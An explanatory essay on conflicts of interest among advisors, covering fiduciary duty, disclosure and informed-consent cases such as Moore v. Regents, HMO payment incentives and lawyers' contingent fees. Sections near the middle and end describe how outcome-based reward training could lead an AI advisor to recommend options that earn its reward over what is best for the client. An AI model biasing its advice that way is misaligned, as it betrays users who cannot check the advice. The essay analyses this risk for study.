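# Fiduciary duty, conflict disclosure and informed consent for advisors with a stake in the outcome, and their use for AI advisors

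## What it means for an advisor to have a stake, and the four kinds of rule that answer it

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers help people with decisions that are hard to make alone, and they often earn more if the client decides one way than another. A surgeon collects a fee if the patient agrees to the operation, and an insurance broker collects a commission if the customer buys the policy. The oldest legal answer is fiduciary duty, which obliges certain advisors to act with loyalty and care for the people who rely on them. It has roots in Roman law and English equity. Other rules make advisors disclose what they stand to gain, require the client's informed consent, set a standard for the advice, or forbid the payment. The same problem now arises for chatbots that give advice, because a company can train a model on what users do after the model advises them.

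A stake is anything an advisor gains or loses depending on the client's decision or its consequences. Stakes would matter much less if clients could tell good advice from bad.

### Why clients rely on advice they cannot check

Suppose a broken-down car needs only a small adjustment to the motor, but the mechanic replaces the whole engine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use this example to explain what economists call a credence good, something whose buyer does not know which quality they need. The car runs again either way, so the owner pays for an engine and never learns that an adjustment would have been enough. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) point out that the expert's advantage often lasts after the purchase, since the customer may still be unable to verify what they received. Patients are in a similar position. In *Canterbury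 v. Spence* (1972), a leading American case on consent to surgery, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit described the patient's dependence on the doctor for information as "well-nigh abject".

Most rules in this area are based on the advisor's circumstances rather than the advisor's character, because motives and advice are both hard to judge. Professionals accused of having a stake often ask to be judged on their record or their advice rather than their finances. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter from a 2009 report on American medicine, explains the difficulties with both. Outsiders can rarely infer a doctor's motives, because care consists of many small judgments, and a serious attempt to find out would be slow and intrusive. Most people affected by the advice lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the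 knowledge may reach a verdict only after the harm. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side.

### Three ways of being paid

A commission is a payment the advisor receives from the seller of what the client buys, whatever the payment is called. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) lists consultant fees, royalties and travel grants among the inducements that medical companies give to doctors, and cites a case in which makers of hip and knee implants allegedly paid physician consultants over $800 million between 2002 and 2006.

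An advisor who is paid per service has a stake in the advice even when no third party is involved. A mechanic who charges for each job earns more from a new engine than from an adjustment, whoever made the engine. This gives the mechanic an incentive to recommend more work, which a ban on commissions would not change.

Payment by result ties the advisor's income to the outcome. A lawyer's contingent fee, for example, is owed only if the case succeeds. This gives advisor and client a shared interest in success, but it is harmless only to the extent that the result that earns the fee matches the result the client wants.

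The National Academies' chapter counts professional advancement, recognition, and favors to friends and family as stakes, along with money. It concentrates on money because financial interests are easier to measure and to regulate fairly, though they are not necessarily more corrupting. Even small gifts may influence decisions.

### The legal vocabulary

A conflict of interest is a stake that could pull the advice away from what is best for the client, whether or not it does. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict every time she considers prescribing its drug, even when the drug is the right one. The National Academies define a conflict as a risk that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as the patient's health. Saying that an advisor has a conflict therefore describes her situation and doesn't accuse her of anything.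 The term doesn't cover a clash between two duties, such as when a doctor must choose between keeping an infectious patient's secret and protecting someone the patient might infect.

A fiduciary is someone legally required to act with loyalty and care toward a person who relies on them. The duty of care demands competent and diligent advice, and the duty of loyalty forbids putting one's own or a third party's interest ahead of the client's. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from an American law firm, gives the example of a lawyer who misses a filing deadline, which may breach the duty of care, and one who conceals a conflict of interest, which may breach the duty of loyalty. A firm can support care with checklists and training, but loyalty is harder to audit because disloyal advice can still be competent.

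A material fact is one that a reasonable client or patient would want to know before deciding. *Canterbury* concerned a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with back pain who had spinal surgery in 1959. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than any other. The young man fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. At trial the surgeon put the risk of paralysis at about one percent of such operations, and said that telling patients about it was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed. The D.C. Circuit rejected the usual rule at the time, which judged a doctor's disclosure by the custom of other doctors. It held that a risk counts as material when a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably give it weight in deciding on the treatment, and that even a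 very small chance of serious disablement can qualify. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide.

Informed consent is permission from a competent person who has been told what matters to the decision and is free to refuse. A patient gives it by agreeing to an operation after hearing its risks, the alternatives and the likely result of doing nothing. *Canterbury* allows exceptions for emergencies and for patients whom the information would harm, but a doctor may not withhold it merely because the patient might refuse.

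Two further terms, suitability and best interest, come from the sale of investments. A suitability rule requires a recommendation to fit the client's circumstances, but not to be the best one available. *2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires a reasonable basis for believing that an investment suits the customer's age, finances, goals and tolerance for risk. A stock fund might suit a thirty-year-old saving for retirement even though a cheaper fund holds nearly the same shares. A best-interest standard is stricter because the recommendation must serve the client's interest and not put the advisor's first. A broker who chose the more expensive fund because it paid him more would violate this standard.

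### The four remedies, worked through one example

Suppose a client must choose between two options. Option A is worth 100 to the client. Option B is worth 80 and pays the advisor a commission of 30, while A pays the advisor nothing. The advisor cares about the client's benefit and also about their own gain, and gives that gain a weight of w. At w = 0 the advisor thinks only of the client; at w = 1 a dollar in the advisor's pocket counts as much as a dollar in the client's. The advisor recommends B when

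80 + 30w > 100,

that is, when w is above 2/3. An advisor can therefore care more about the client's money than about their own and still give the worse advice. The threshold is the client's loss divided by the advisor's gain, 20/30, so a bigger commission or a smaller difference between the options brings it down. If A's seller also paid 30, the two commissions would cancel and A would win at any w. Inderst and Ottaviani reach a similar result in their model of two sellers competing for one advisor's recommendation: when the sellers are equally cost-efficient, their commissions balance and customers end up with the right product.

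Disclosure can change how much the client values B. A client who has never heard of the commission takes the recommendation as a sign that B is the better option. A client who is told about the 30 may value B less or ask someone else. Suppose half of the informed clients turn B down and find A elsewhere. The average loss to clients falls from 20 to 10, but the advisor's threshold is still 2/3, because the clients who leave do as well as if the advisor had recommended A, and those who stay still bring in 30. Disclosure then protects clients without improving the advice, though it might improve the advice indirectly by shrinking the commission. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a seller that raises a disclosed commission has to accept a lower price, so disclosure reduces what sellers pay advisors. If the 30 fell to 15, the threshold would double to 4/3. But in the same model, disclosure cuts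 the commissions of the more cost-efficient seller most, and where advisors already care a great deal about fit, that seller loses sales it should have made. All of this relies on the demanding assumption that customers draw the correct inference from what they hear.

Consent changes the chance that B goes ahead by giving the client a veto. The client has to know about A to use the veto well. If the client can see both the 100 and the 80, w stops mattering, but people go to advisors because they cannot work out those numbers for themselves. A patient can weigh a one percent risk of paralysis against back pain, but the owner of the broken-down car cannot weigh an adjustment against a new engine unless somebody honest explains what is wrong with the motor.

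A standard for the advice acts on w, usually through penalties. An advisor who expects to lose 15 in fines or lost business for recommending B nets only 15 from it, and the threshold again rises to 4/3. Inderst and Ottaviani trace an advisor's concern for suitability to fines, fear of losing a licence and professional standards. (Their w measures that concern, so it runs opposite to the w in this example.) A suitability rule that accepts anything worth 70 or more to the client permits B, whereas a best-interest rule rules it out as long as A is on offer and somebody can later show that A was better.

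Removing the stake sets the 30 to zero. The advisor would then prefer B only if 80 exceeded 100, which is false whatever the value of w, so nobody has to judge the advisor's motives or test the client's understanding. But the advisor still has to be paid, and the new form of payment may create its own stake, as payment per service does.

Regulators often combine the four kinds of rule. The eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the federal rule for American brokers who advise ordinary customers, requires brokers to disclose material facts about conflicts in writing and to act in the customer's best interest when making a recommendation. Firms must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on selling specific securities within a limited period. The rule does not require the customer's consent, but investment advisers, who are fiduciaries under federal law, need consent to any conflict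 they keep. The *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), from the SEC, the federal securities regulator, adds that the disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict, so an adviser who already has a conflict cannot say only that he "may" have one. Even with disclosure and consent, the advice must still be in the client's best interest.

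### Bias without any intent to deceive

An advisor who wrongly recommends B often believes that B is better, although the example suggests that the advisor always knows A is better. The 80 is an estimate of B's value, and the advisor's stake can bias that estimate. An advisor who thinks B is worth 105 will recommend it in good faith even at w = 0.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments shifted along with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they were saying. *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues) varied when advisors learned about their incentive. Those who learned of it before evaluating the investments changed their own beliefs about which investment was better.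 Advisors still gave biased advice when they had only minimal justifications for it, and stopped only when the experimenters removed every justification.

Evidence from working advisors points the same way, though it is weaker. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisors' own portfolios with their clients'. The advisors also traded too often, chased past returns and bought expensive funds when investing for themselves, and they earned about −3% a year after costs, much like their clients. They evidently believed in the advice they gave. The comparison cannot show whether commissions had produced those beliefs or firms had hired people who already held them.

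American law recognizes, at least on paper, that advisors can be biased without knowing it. Both the broker rule and the SEC interpretation cover interests that might incline an advisor "consciously or unconsciously", a phrase from a 1963 Supreme Court decision. But a penalty for knowingly bad advice has little effect on an advisor who thinks the advice is good, and such an advisor will see little to confess when disclosing the commission. Removing the stake does not require the advisor to recognize the bias.

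### How training by reward creates something like a stake

A language model is a program that writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and drawing from those probabilities. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the probabilities. Developers first fit the parameters by having the model predict huge quantities of existing text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a human rater, a second model that imitates raters, or a record of what the user did next. For example, a developer might give a score of 1 when the user buys and 0 when the user does not. Suppose 60% of users buy after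 a recommendation of B and 40% after a recommendation of A. If p is the model's probability of recommending B, then in the simplest version of the algorithm the push towards B at each step is proportional to p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.4), which does not depend on the client's 100 and 80. This push is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so with enough training the model recommends B almost every time.

A model can lean toward a seller without being paid or wanting anything. A commission changes a human advisor's recommendation because the advisor expects the money; a reward changes a model's recommendation because training has already favored the answers that earned it. In both cases the advice comes to depend on something other than the client's good, so an outcome-trained advisor, a model whose training rewarded it for what happened after its advice, can be said to have a stake. If the developer's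 reward were the client's benefit plus w times the seller's gain, training would favor B when w was above the same threshold of 2/3. A reward for purchases alone counts the client's benefit only where it produces a sale. ZwillGen notes that developers may build in such incentives without intending any disloyalty, and long before any client arrives. Ending a human advisor's commission removes the reason to favor B, but a model trained to favor B keeps doing so after the rewards stop, until someone retrains it.

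## Moore v. Regents: when a doctor's own interest becomes part of informed consent

Informed-consent cases usually concern the dangers of a treatment, such as the one percent risk of paralysis in *Canterbury*. *Moore v. Regents of University of California*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1990, concerned a doctor's undisclosed research plans for the organ he was advising his patient to have removed.

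### The operation and the cell line

John Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in October 1976, shortly after learning that he had hairy-cell leukemia. His physician there, David Golde, confirmed the diagnosis, told Moore he had reason to fear for his life, and recommended removing his spleen. Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation, Golde and Shirley Quan, a university researcher, arranged to send pieces of the spleen to a research unit for work unrelated to Moore's care, but did not tell him. Surgeons removed the spleen on October 20.

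Over the next seven years Moore travelled several times from Seattle to Los Angeles, because Golde told him that his health required the visits and that only UCLA could do the procedures. Each time Golde took samples, including blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. By August 1979 he had turned some of Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely. The cells were valuable because they overproduced certain proteins that regulate the immune system. The trade press predicted that the market for such proteins would reach about $3 billion by 1990. The university applied for a patent in 1981 and received it in 1984. Golde and Quan were the named inventors and would each get a share of any royalties. Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, made Golde a paid consultant and gave him the right to buy 75,000 shares at a cent each. It also agreed to pay him and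 the university at least $330,000 over three years for exclusive access to the research. The drug company Sandoz later joined the deal and added $110,000. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was repeatedly told that they had none.

This is Moore's account, which had not been tested at trial. The defendants had asked the trial judge to throw the case out, and a court ruling on such a request assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The decision therefore settled what a doctor in Golde's position must disclose, but not whether Golde had done what Moore said.

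### From the right to decide to the doctor's finances

The Supreme Court of California began with three principles it regarded as settled. An adult of sound mind has the right to decide whether to undergo treatment. Consent to treatment is effective only if it is informed. A doctor who asks for consent has a fiduciary duty to disclose everything material to the patient's decision.

The court still had to show that a doctor's own interest can be material. Doctors decide on a treatment by weighing its benefits and risks to the patient. A doctor who also considers his own research may be tempted to order a procedure that is useful to science but does little or nothing for the patient. A reasonable patient would want to know about that possibility before agreeing. The court therefore held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose any personal interest, whether in research or in money, that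 is unrelated to the patient's health and may affect his medical judgment. A patient who is not told can sue for breach of fiduciary duty or for lack of informed consent, which the court treated as two descriptions of the same claim.

Golde argued that research on cells already outside the body could not harm the patient. The court accepted this for a doctor who thinks of the research only after the procedure, but said that a doctor who already has the plan might take it into account "consciously or unconsciously" when recommending the procedure. Moore therefore had no claim over the blood tests of October 5, because he did not allege that Golde had a research plan by then, but he did have a claim over the operation two weeks later. The timing of an incentive also mattered in the experiments by Gneezy and colleagues.

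The trial judge had also thought that Moore needed to allege that the operation had no medical purpose. Moore could hardly have alleged this, since his spleen was grossly enlarged and he improved after the operation. The Supreme Court of California disagreed with the judge, holding that Golde's interest was a potential conflict, and therefore material, even if every competent doctor would have recommended the same operation.

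### Who decides what is material

*Moore* took its test of materiality from the Supreme Court of California's *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), which followed *Canterbury* by five months. Ralph Cobbs had surgery for an ulcer after a surgeon explained the operation but none of its risks. One was injury to the spleen, which happens in about 5% of such operations. Cobbs lost his spleen, developed a new ulcer, had half his stomach removed in a third operation, and later bled internally again. The jury awarded him $23,800. The court found insufficient evidence that the surgeon had operated carelessly, and it ordered a new trial because the jury might have based its verdict on carelessness rather than on the missing warning.

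In *Cobbs* the Supreme Court of California separated two tasks that doctors had tended to treat as one. Knowing an operation's risks and chance of success takes medical training, but weighing them against a patient's hopes and fears does not. The court therefore held that a doctor must tell the patient whatever is material to the decision, regardless of the profession's custom. A doctor need not give a "mini-course in medical science" or recite the remote dangers of a blood test. For a complicated procedure, the doctor must explain any known risk of death or serious harm, and add whatever else a skilled practitioner would mention. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1988), applying this California rule, faulted a trial judge for thinking that the common practice of local doctors could excuse silence about a risk.

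The argument applies fairly easily to a doctor's finances, because medical training does not equip anyone to judge how much a patient should mind that her surgeon owns shares in the company that will use her cells.

Guise (1991), in *Expansion of the Scope of Disclosure Required under the Informed Consent Doctrine*, concludes that California doctors must disclose any interest that gives them conflicting loyalties. The court in *Moore* was more lenient in a footnote, allowing that a research interest might play so small a part in recommending a procedure the patient needs that it is not material and need not be disclosed, much like a remote risk. The court gave no way to measure this, and the doctor with the interest has to make the first estimate.

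British law arrived at a similar test much later. In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor had not told Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic, that she had a 9 to 10% risk of a serious complication during a vaginal birth. According to Legal Action Group's case summary, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, the doctor did not mention the risk because most women who heard of it chose a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. The complication happened, and Montgomery's son Sam was injured at birth in 1999. Gilmartin (2015), in *A reasonable patient*, an article for a medical defence organisation, puts the award at £5.25 million.

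The Scottish courts had judged the doctor's silence mainly by whether responsible doctors would have done the same. The UK Supreme Court replaced that test with a two-part one. A risk is material if a reasonable patient would probably think it significant, as in *Canterbury*, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from *Rogers v Whitaker*, an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other. If the test applied to a doctor's stake in the treatment, this part would protect a patient who has told her doctor that she distrusts drug-company money, even if most patients would not care about a consulting fee. But the test covers the risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it, and nobody in *Montgomery* had a financial interest in the birth, so the case is weaker authority than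 *Moore* for requiring doctors to disclose one.

*Montgomery* is more useful on whether patients should have to ask. Earlier British judges had given weight to a patient's questions. The UK Supreme Court called this "a reversal of logic", because the patients who know least are the least able to ask and most need the information. This reasoning is even stronger when a doctor has a hidden interest, because anyone facing surgery can guess that it has risks, but few leukemia patients would think to ask about patents. Moore did ask, and the answer he says he received was false.

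### The worry that disclosure distracts the patient

The Supreme Court of California admitted that requiring doctors to disclose their interests could distort a patient's decision by drawing his attention away from "the requirements of his health". A patient who learns that his physician wants his spleen for research might refuse an operation that would prolong his life.

The court answered that California law lets patients determine where their own interests lie, and that unlimited discretion for the doctor would defeat that right. This argument concerns who has the authority to decide. It does not show that patients decide well once they know about a doctor's personal interest, which has to be studied through experiments and the public registers of payments to doctors.

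*Cobbs*, like *Canterbury*, lets doctors withhold information that would harm the patient. *Moore* barred doctors with a personal stake from most uses of this exception, because it assumes that the doctor is acting solely for the patient. Without that limit, doctors with the strongest conflicts of interest would benefit most from the exception. A doctor who orders a procedure partly for his research, for example, cannot withhold that fact on the ground that the patient might object to the research.

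### A narrow kind of fiduciary

The Supreme Court of California uses the word "fiduciary" freely in its opinion but narrows its meaning in a footnote. In this setting, the court explains, the word means only that a doctor must disclose all facts material to the patient's decision. A doctor is not the patient's financial adviser. He must disclose his own interests because they may affect his medical judgment, not because he has a duty to protect the patient's money.

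This duty is much narrower than a trustee's duty of loyalty, because a doctor may keep a financial or research interest after disclosing it and obtaining the patient's consent. Golde did not have to give up the research, avoid the stock or offer Moore a share of the profits. The court noted that no law stops doctors from doing research in the field where they treat patients, and that medical progress often depends on those who do.

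Justice Stanley Mosk, who had written *Cobbs*, objected in dissent that the duty to disclose let a patient refuse the use of his cells but not agree to it on condition of a share in the proceeds. Moore had sought a share by suing for conversion, the wrongful use of another person's property. The majority refused to extend that claim to cells taken for research. Conversion does not require fault, so the claim would have exposed every laboratory that received a sample to liability, including those with no reason to suspect a problem. The majority also considered the claim unnecessary, because the duty to disclose would protect patients directly.

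### Interested parties outside the consulting room

Golde was one of five defendants. The other four were the university's governing board (the Regents), Quan, Genetics Institute and Sandoz, and all had a stake in Moore's cells. The Supreme Court of California held that none of the four had a duty of their own to tell Moore about it, because they were not physicians, had no fiduciary relationship with him and had no duty to obtain his consent.

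The other defendants could still be liable for what Golde did, for example under the rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. The court left open whether that rule applied to the university. It was scathing about Moore's use of a stock paragraph declaring every defendant the agent and partner of every other. He never specifically alleged that anyone except Golde knew he had not received a proper disclosure. Justice Allen Broussard, who agreed with only part of the decision, thought the complaint was sufficient because all the defendants had joined the venture by September 1983, when Golde was still calling Moore to Los Angeles for samples.

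Mosk thought this gap could let "the true exploiters" escape. A researcher, an employer or a company may be more involved in the business than the treating doctor and make more money from it, yet never meet the patient. The duty belongs to whoever asks for consent, so the patient learns of other people's interests only if the doctor knows of them and passes them on. Suppose a hospital has a stake in a device and writes the treatment guideline that its doctors follow. A doctor who has no stake herself and doesn't know of the hospital's can recommend the device in good faith without breaking the rule in *Moore*, even though the hospital's interest has shaped her advice.

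### What the patient has to prove

A duty to disclose gives a patient little protection if he cannot win a case over its breach. *Cobbs* treats a missing disclosure as negligence rather than battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent. Battery requires proof only of the touching and the lack of consent, but a patient suing for negligence must also show that the nondisclosure caused an injury, which means showing that he would have refused the treatment had he known. His own word does not settle this, because anyone whose operation went wrong is likely to say so afterwards. The Supreme Court of California therefore asks what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided. *Enholm v. Cohen*, a 2016 California appeal decision excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, adds that the undisclosed risk must have materialized. That requirement makes sense for a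 medical risk such as paralysis, but it is hard to say how it would apply to a doctor's undisclosed shareholding.

Mosk doubted that Moore could meet these requirements. He wrote that no jury would believe a prudent leukemia patient with a grossly enlarged spleen would have refused a routine, life-prolonging operation because his doctor also wanted the tissue. He called the threat of such lawsuits "largely a paper tiger".

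Broussard replied that the return visits were separate from the operation, and that Moore might well prove he would not have kept travelling from Seattle to give samples for somebody else's patent. He also argued more broadly that a patient who sues over a hidden interest should have to show only that the failure to disclose it caused some compensable damage, and that punitive damages should be available in appropriate cases. The majority did not say what damages a patient could recover.

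The objection is a good one when applied to the removal of the spleen. The claim is strongest where the procedure did nothing for the patient, as Moore alleged of the later samples, and weakest where the treatment was justified, although the court required the doctor to disclose his interest even then.

### Doctors paid to do less

Golde had an incentive to do more to his patient. Many American doctors have had the opposite incentive, because they work for health maintenance organizations (HMOs). An HMO receives a fixed fee for each member and must supply whatever care the member needs. It keeps what it does not spend, and commonly rewards its doctors for spending less.

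The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000) concerned an HMO owned by its physicians. One of them, Lori Pegram, found an inflamed mass of six by eight centimeters in Cynthia Herdrich's abdomen. Instead of ordering an ultrasound at a local hospital, Pegram had her wait eight days for one at a facility staffed by the HMO more than 50 miles away. Herdrich's appendix ruptured while she waited. She won $35,000 for malpractice. She also claimed that the HMO had breached a fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, because its physician owners shared a year-end profit that grew as they provided less care. Her lawyer conceded that this claim would have been the same if she had never been sick.

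The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Herdrich's claim. Every HMO has to ration care and give its doctors some reason to do so, while doctors who charge for each service have a reason to provide too much. Rationing makes ruptured appendixes more likely and unnecessary appendectomies less likely, and the justices thought legislatures were better placed than courts to balance these risks. Herdrich wanted the owners to hand back their profits, which would have ended for-profit HMOs, and Congress had promoted them for 27 years.

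The Court also rejected a narrower claim about a single decision that money had influenced. The HMO would reply that its doctor had good medical reasons, and a court could test that reply only against the normal practice of other doctors, so the case would "boil down to a malpractice claim". The ruling covers only ERISA claims about decisions that mix medical judgment with insurance coverage. In a footnote, the Court left open whether an HMO must tell its members how it pays its doctors.

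Malpractice law is a poor substitute for a rule about doctors' personal stakes, because it covers only decisions that fall below competent practice. Suppose an HMO doctor with a financial incentive to order fewer scans denies one to 100 patients, all of them close calls on which competent doctors disagree, and a doctor without the incentive would have ordered it for 30. None of the 100 decisions is malpractice, though 30 patients went without a scan because of the incentive. Even if the law did allow a claim for biased advice, a patient with only these figures could show just a 30% chance that money made the difference in her case, and civil courts generally require more than 50%.

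The Supreme Court of Illinois followed *Pegram* later the same year in *Neade v. Portes*. Anthony Neade, a heavy smoker in his late thirties with a family history of heart disease, kept returning to his clinic with chest pain. Two other doctors there recommended an angiogram, a more specific test for blocked arteries than those he had already had. His primary care physician, Steven Portes, relied on the earlier normal results and refused to authorize it. Neade had a massive heart attack in September 1991 and died nine days later. His HMO gave Portes's group $75,000 a year to pay for referrals and outside tests. The doctors kept 60% of whatever was left at the end of the year and paid for any overrun themselves. Neade's widow said she would have sought a second opinion had she known about this arrangement.

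The court dismissed her fiduciary claim as a duplicate of her malpractice claim. To win either one, she would have had to prove that another doctor would have ordered the angiogram, that the test would have revealed the disease, and that treatment would have saved her husband. Both claims also sought damages for the same death. The court thought it impractical for doctors to keep track of the payment terms of every patient's health plan, and noted that Illinois had recently required plans to describe those terms to members who asked in writing.

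The reasoning works less well when the patient has no physical injury to sue over. *Neade* cites with approval a Minnesota case, *D.A.B. v. Brown* (1997), in which a drug distributor admitted paying a doctor to prescribe its product. The doctor's patients sued him for hiding the payments. The appeal court rejected their claim because it considered it a malpractice claim, and partly because it was concerned that patients would use fiduciary claims to avoid proving actual injury. A patient without a physical injury may therefore have taken a drug because of a secret commission and still have no remedy against the doctor for either malpractice or breach of fiduciary duty.

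The Illinois court distinguished *Moore* on two grounds. It called Golde's alleged conduct far more egregious, and it said that Moore could not have learned of the research unless his doctor told him, whereas an HMO patient could contact the HMO. The second ground depends on patients asking about an arrangement they may never have heard of, an expectation the UK Supreme Court later dismissed as unreal. However, if Portes testified at the malpractice trial, the judge could still let the jury hear about the fund as a reason to doubt his explanation for refusing the test.

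## Advisors paid by results: the lawyer's contingent fee and the investment adviser's performance fee

An injury lawyer's contingent fee is written into a contract that the client signs, whereas the patient in *Neade* had never heard of the fund the doctors shared. The fee also seems to align the lawyer's interests with the client's, since the lawyer earns more when the client recovers more. Among human advisors, the contingent fee is the closest parallel to training a model on outcomes, because in both cases somebody picks a measurable result and rewards the advisor for producing it.

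### What the Model Rules permit

American lawyers must follow state rules of conduct, most of them based on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.5, reproduced in the ABA's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, requires every fee to be reasonable and every contingent fee to be set out in a written agreement signed by the client. The agreement must state the lawyer's percentage for settlement, trial or appeal, and whether expenses are deducted before or after that percentage is calculated. On a recovery of $90,000 with $9,000 in expenses, a one-third fee is $27,000 if expenses are deducted first and $30,000 if they are not. When the case ends, the lawyer must send the client a statement of the result and of how the client's share was calculated. Rule 1.5 does not require the lawyer to explain that a percentage fee may give lawyer and client different reasons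 to settle.

The same rule bans contingent fees in two kinds of case. A lawyer may not make a fee depend on securing a divorce, or on the amount of alimony or property the client obtains in one. A lawyer with such a fee would lose it if the couple reconciled. A lawyer also may not defend a criminal case for a contingent fee. Suppose a prosecutor offers a plea bargain of one year in prison, and the client would have a 40% chance of acquittal at trial and a 60% chance of a ten-year sentence. Going to trial would mean six years in prison on average, but a lawyer paid only for an acquittal would earn nothing from the plea and so has a reason to recommend trial.

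Rule 1.8(i) bars lawyers from owning part of a claim they are handling. The version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch makes exceptions for a lien that secures the lawyer's fee and for a reasonable contingent fee in a civil case. The ban descends from the old offences of maintenance (supporting a stranger's lawsuit) and champerty (doing so for a share of the proceeds). A comment in the Texas rules, *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, describes the contingent fee as an exception to that tradition. A one-third fee looks much like owning a third of the claim financially, but it leaves the client more control, because a lawyer who co-owned the claim would be harder to dismiss.

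### A settlement offer on which lawyer and client disagree

Suppose an injured client has agreed to pay the lawyer one third of any recovery, and the defendant offers $90,000. A settlement would give the client $60,000 and the lawyer $30,000. A trial would bring a 60% chance of $200,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, and it would cost the lawyer $15,000 worth of work. The average recovery at trial is therefore $120,000, of which the client would receive $80,000 and the lawyer $40,000, or $25,000 after the cost of the work. On average, refusing the offer would leave the client $20,000 better off and the lawyer $5,000 worse off.

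The disagreement arises because they share the recovery but not the work. Let S be the offer, E the average award at trial, f the lawyer's fraction and c the cost of the lawyer's work. The client gains on average from a trial whenever E is larger than S. The lawyer gains only when

f(E − S) > c,

which means that the trial must beat the offer by more than c/f, or $45,000 here. The two therefore disagree about every offer between $75,000 and $120,000. A defendant who can guess these figures has little reason to offer much more than $75,000.

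The client's preferred choice can leave the client and lawyer worse off overall. If the offer were $110,000, a trial would still add about $6,700 to the client's average share, but it would cost the lawyer about $11,700 because the client doesn't pay for the lawyer's extra time.

Changing the percentage changes who wants what. The table keeps the $90,000 offer and varies the fee.

| Fee | Client, settlement | Client, trial | Lawyer, settlement | Lawyer, trial |
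|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $60,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| One fifth | $72,000 | $96,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| One third of the first $100,000, 10% of the rest | $60,000 | $94,000 | $30,000 | $11,000 |
| One third on settlement, 40% after trial | $60,000 | $72,000 | $30,000 | $33,000 |

A lower percentage leaves the client with more of whatever the lawyer wins, but it gives the lawyer more incentive to settle. The sliding scale in the third row strengthens that incentive, because the lawyer does the same work for a tenth of the extra money. Under the fee in the last row, both prefer to go to trial, but this depends on setting the percentage carefully. If the percentage after trial were 45%, the lawyer would want to refuse offers between $99,000 and $117,000 that the client would do better to accept.

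Calandrillo (2024) argues that contingent fees give lawyers too much incentive to settle cases that their clients would do better to take to trial, and proposes a hybrid fee that also reflects the lawyer's effort. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, agree that the contingent fee only partly aligns the interests of lawyer and client, but regard hourly billing as worse. A lawyer paid by the hour earns more from a trial whether or not the client wins. They quote Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in 1986 that an imperfect alignment of interests "is better than a conflict of interests".

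A developer could create the same gap in software. If a legal model's reward were one third of the client's recovery minus the cost of running the model through a long case, training could teach it to recommend the $90,000, even though every extra dollar recovered would raise its reward.

### The client's veto and the limits of consent

Under Model Rule 1.2(a), the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must follow that decision. The client may have good reasons to settle, since a trial carries a 40% chance of recovering nothing and only the client knows how much that risk matters. Someone with a single case and hospital bills to pay can't average out the losses the way a lawyer with fifty such cases can.

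But the 60% estimate comes from the lawyer. At these figures, a trial is worth more than the offer to the client if the chance of winning is above 45%, but to the lawyer only if it is above 67.5%. If the lawyer puts the chance at 40%, the client will probably agree to settle, and the veto will not protect them. The lawyer may sincerely believe that estimate. In the experiments by Gneezy and colleagues, advisors who learned of their incentive early came to believe in the recommendation they were paid to make.

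The American Bar Association's general rule on conflicts, *Rule 1.7*, applies when one client's interests are directly opposed to another's, or when the lawyer's own interests or duties to others create a significant risk of materially limiting the work for a client. The lawyer may continue only on four conditions, which Klingler lists in an article that criticizes how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. The lawyer must reasonably believe that competent and diligent representation is still possible. The law must not forbid the arrangement, and the lawyer must not represent two clients in the same proceeding when one is making a claim against the other. Each affected client must also give informed consent, confirmed in writing.

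A client's signature satisfies only the last of these conditions. When one of the others fails, lawyers call the conflict nonconsentable. Ten people accused of serving as false presidential electors in Georgia shared one lawyer, and each signed a consent to keep her. Law360's *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023) argues that those signatures could not be enough if one client accused another of a crime. Any defence of the accuser would harm the accused, however well the conflict was explained to them. The limit also makes sense because clients usually learn what a conflict means from the lawyer who has it, so their consent is least reliable where the conflict has already damaged the lawyer's judgment.

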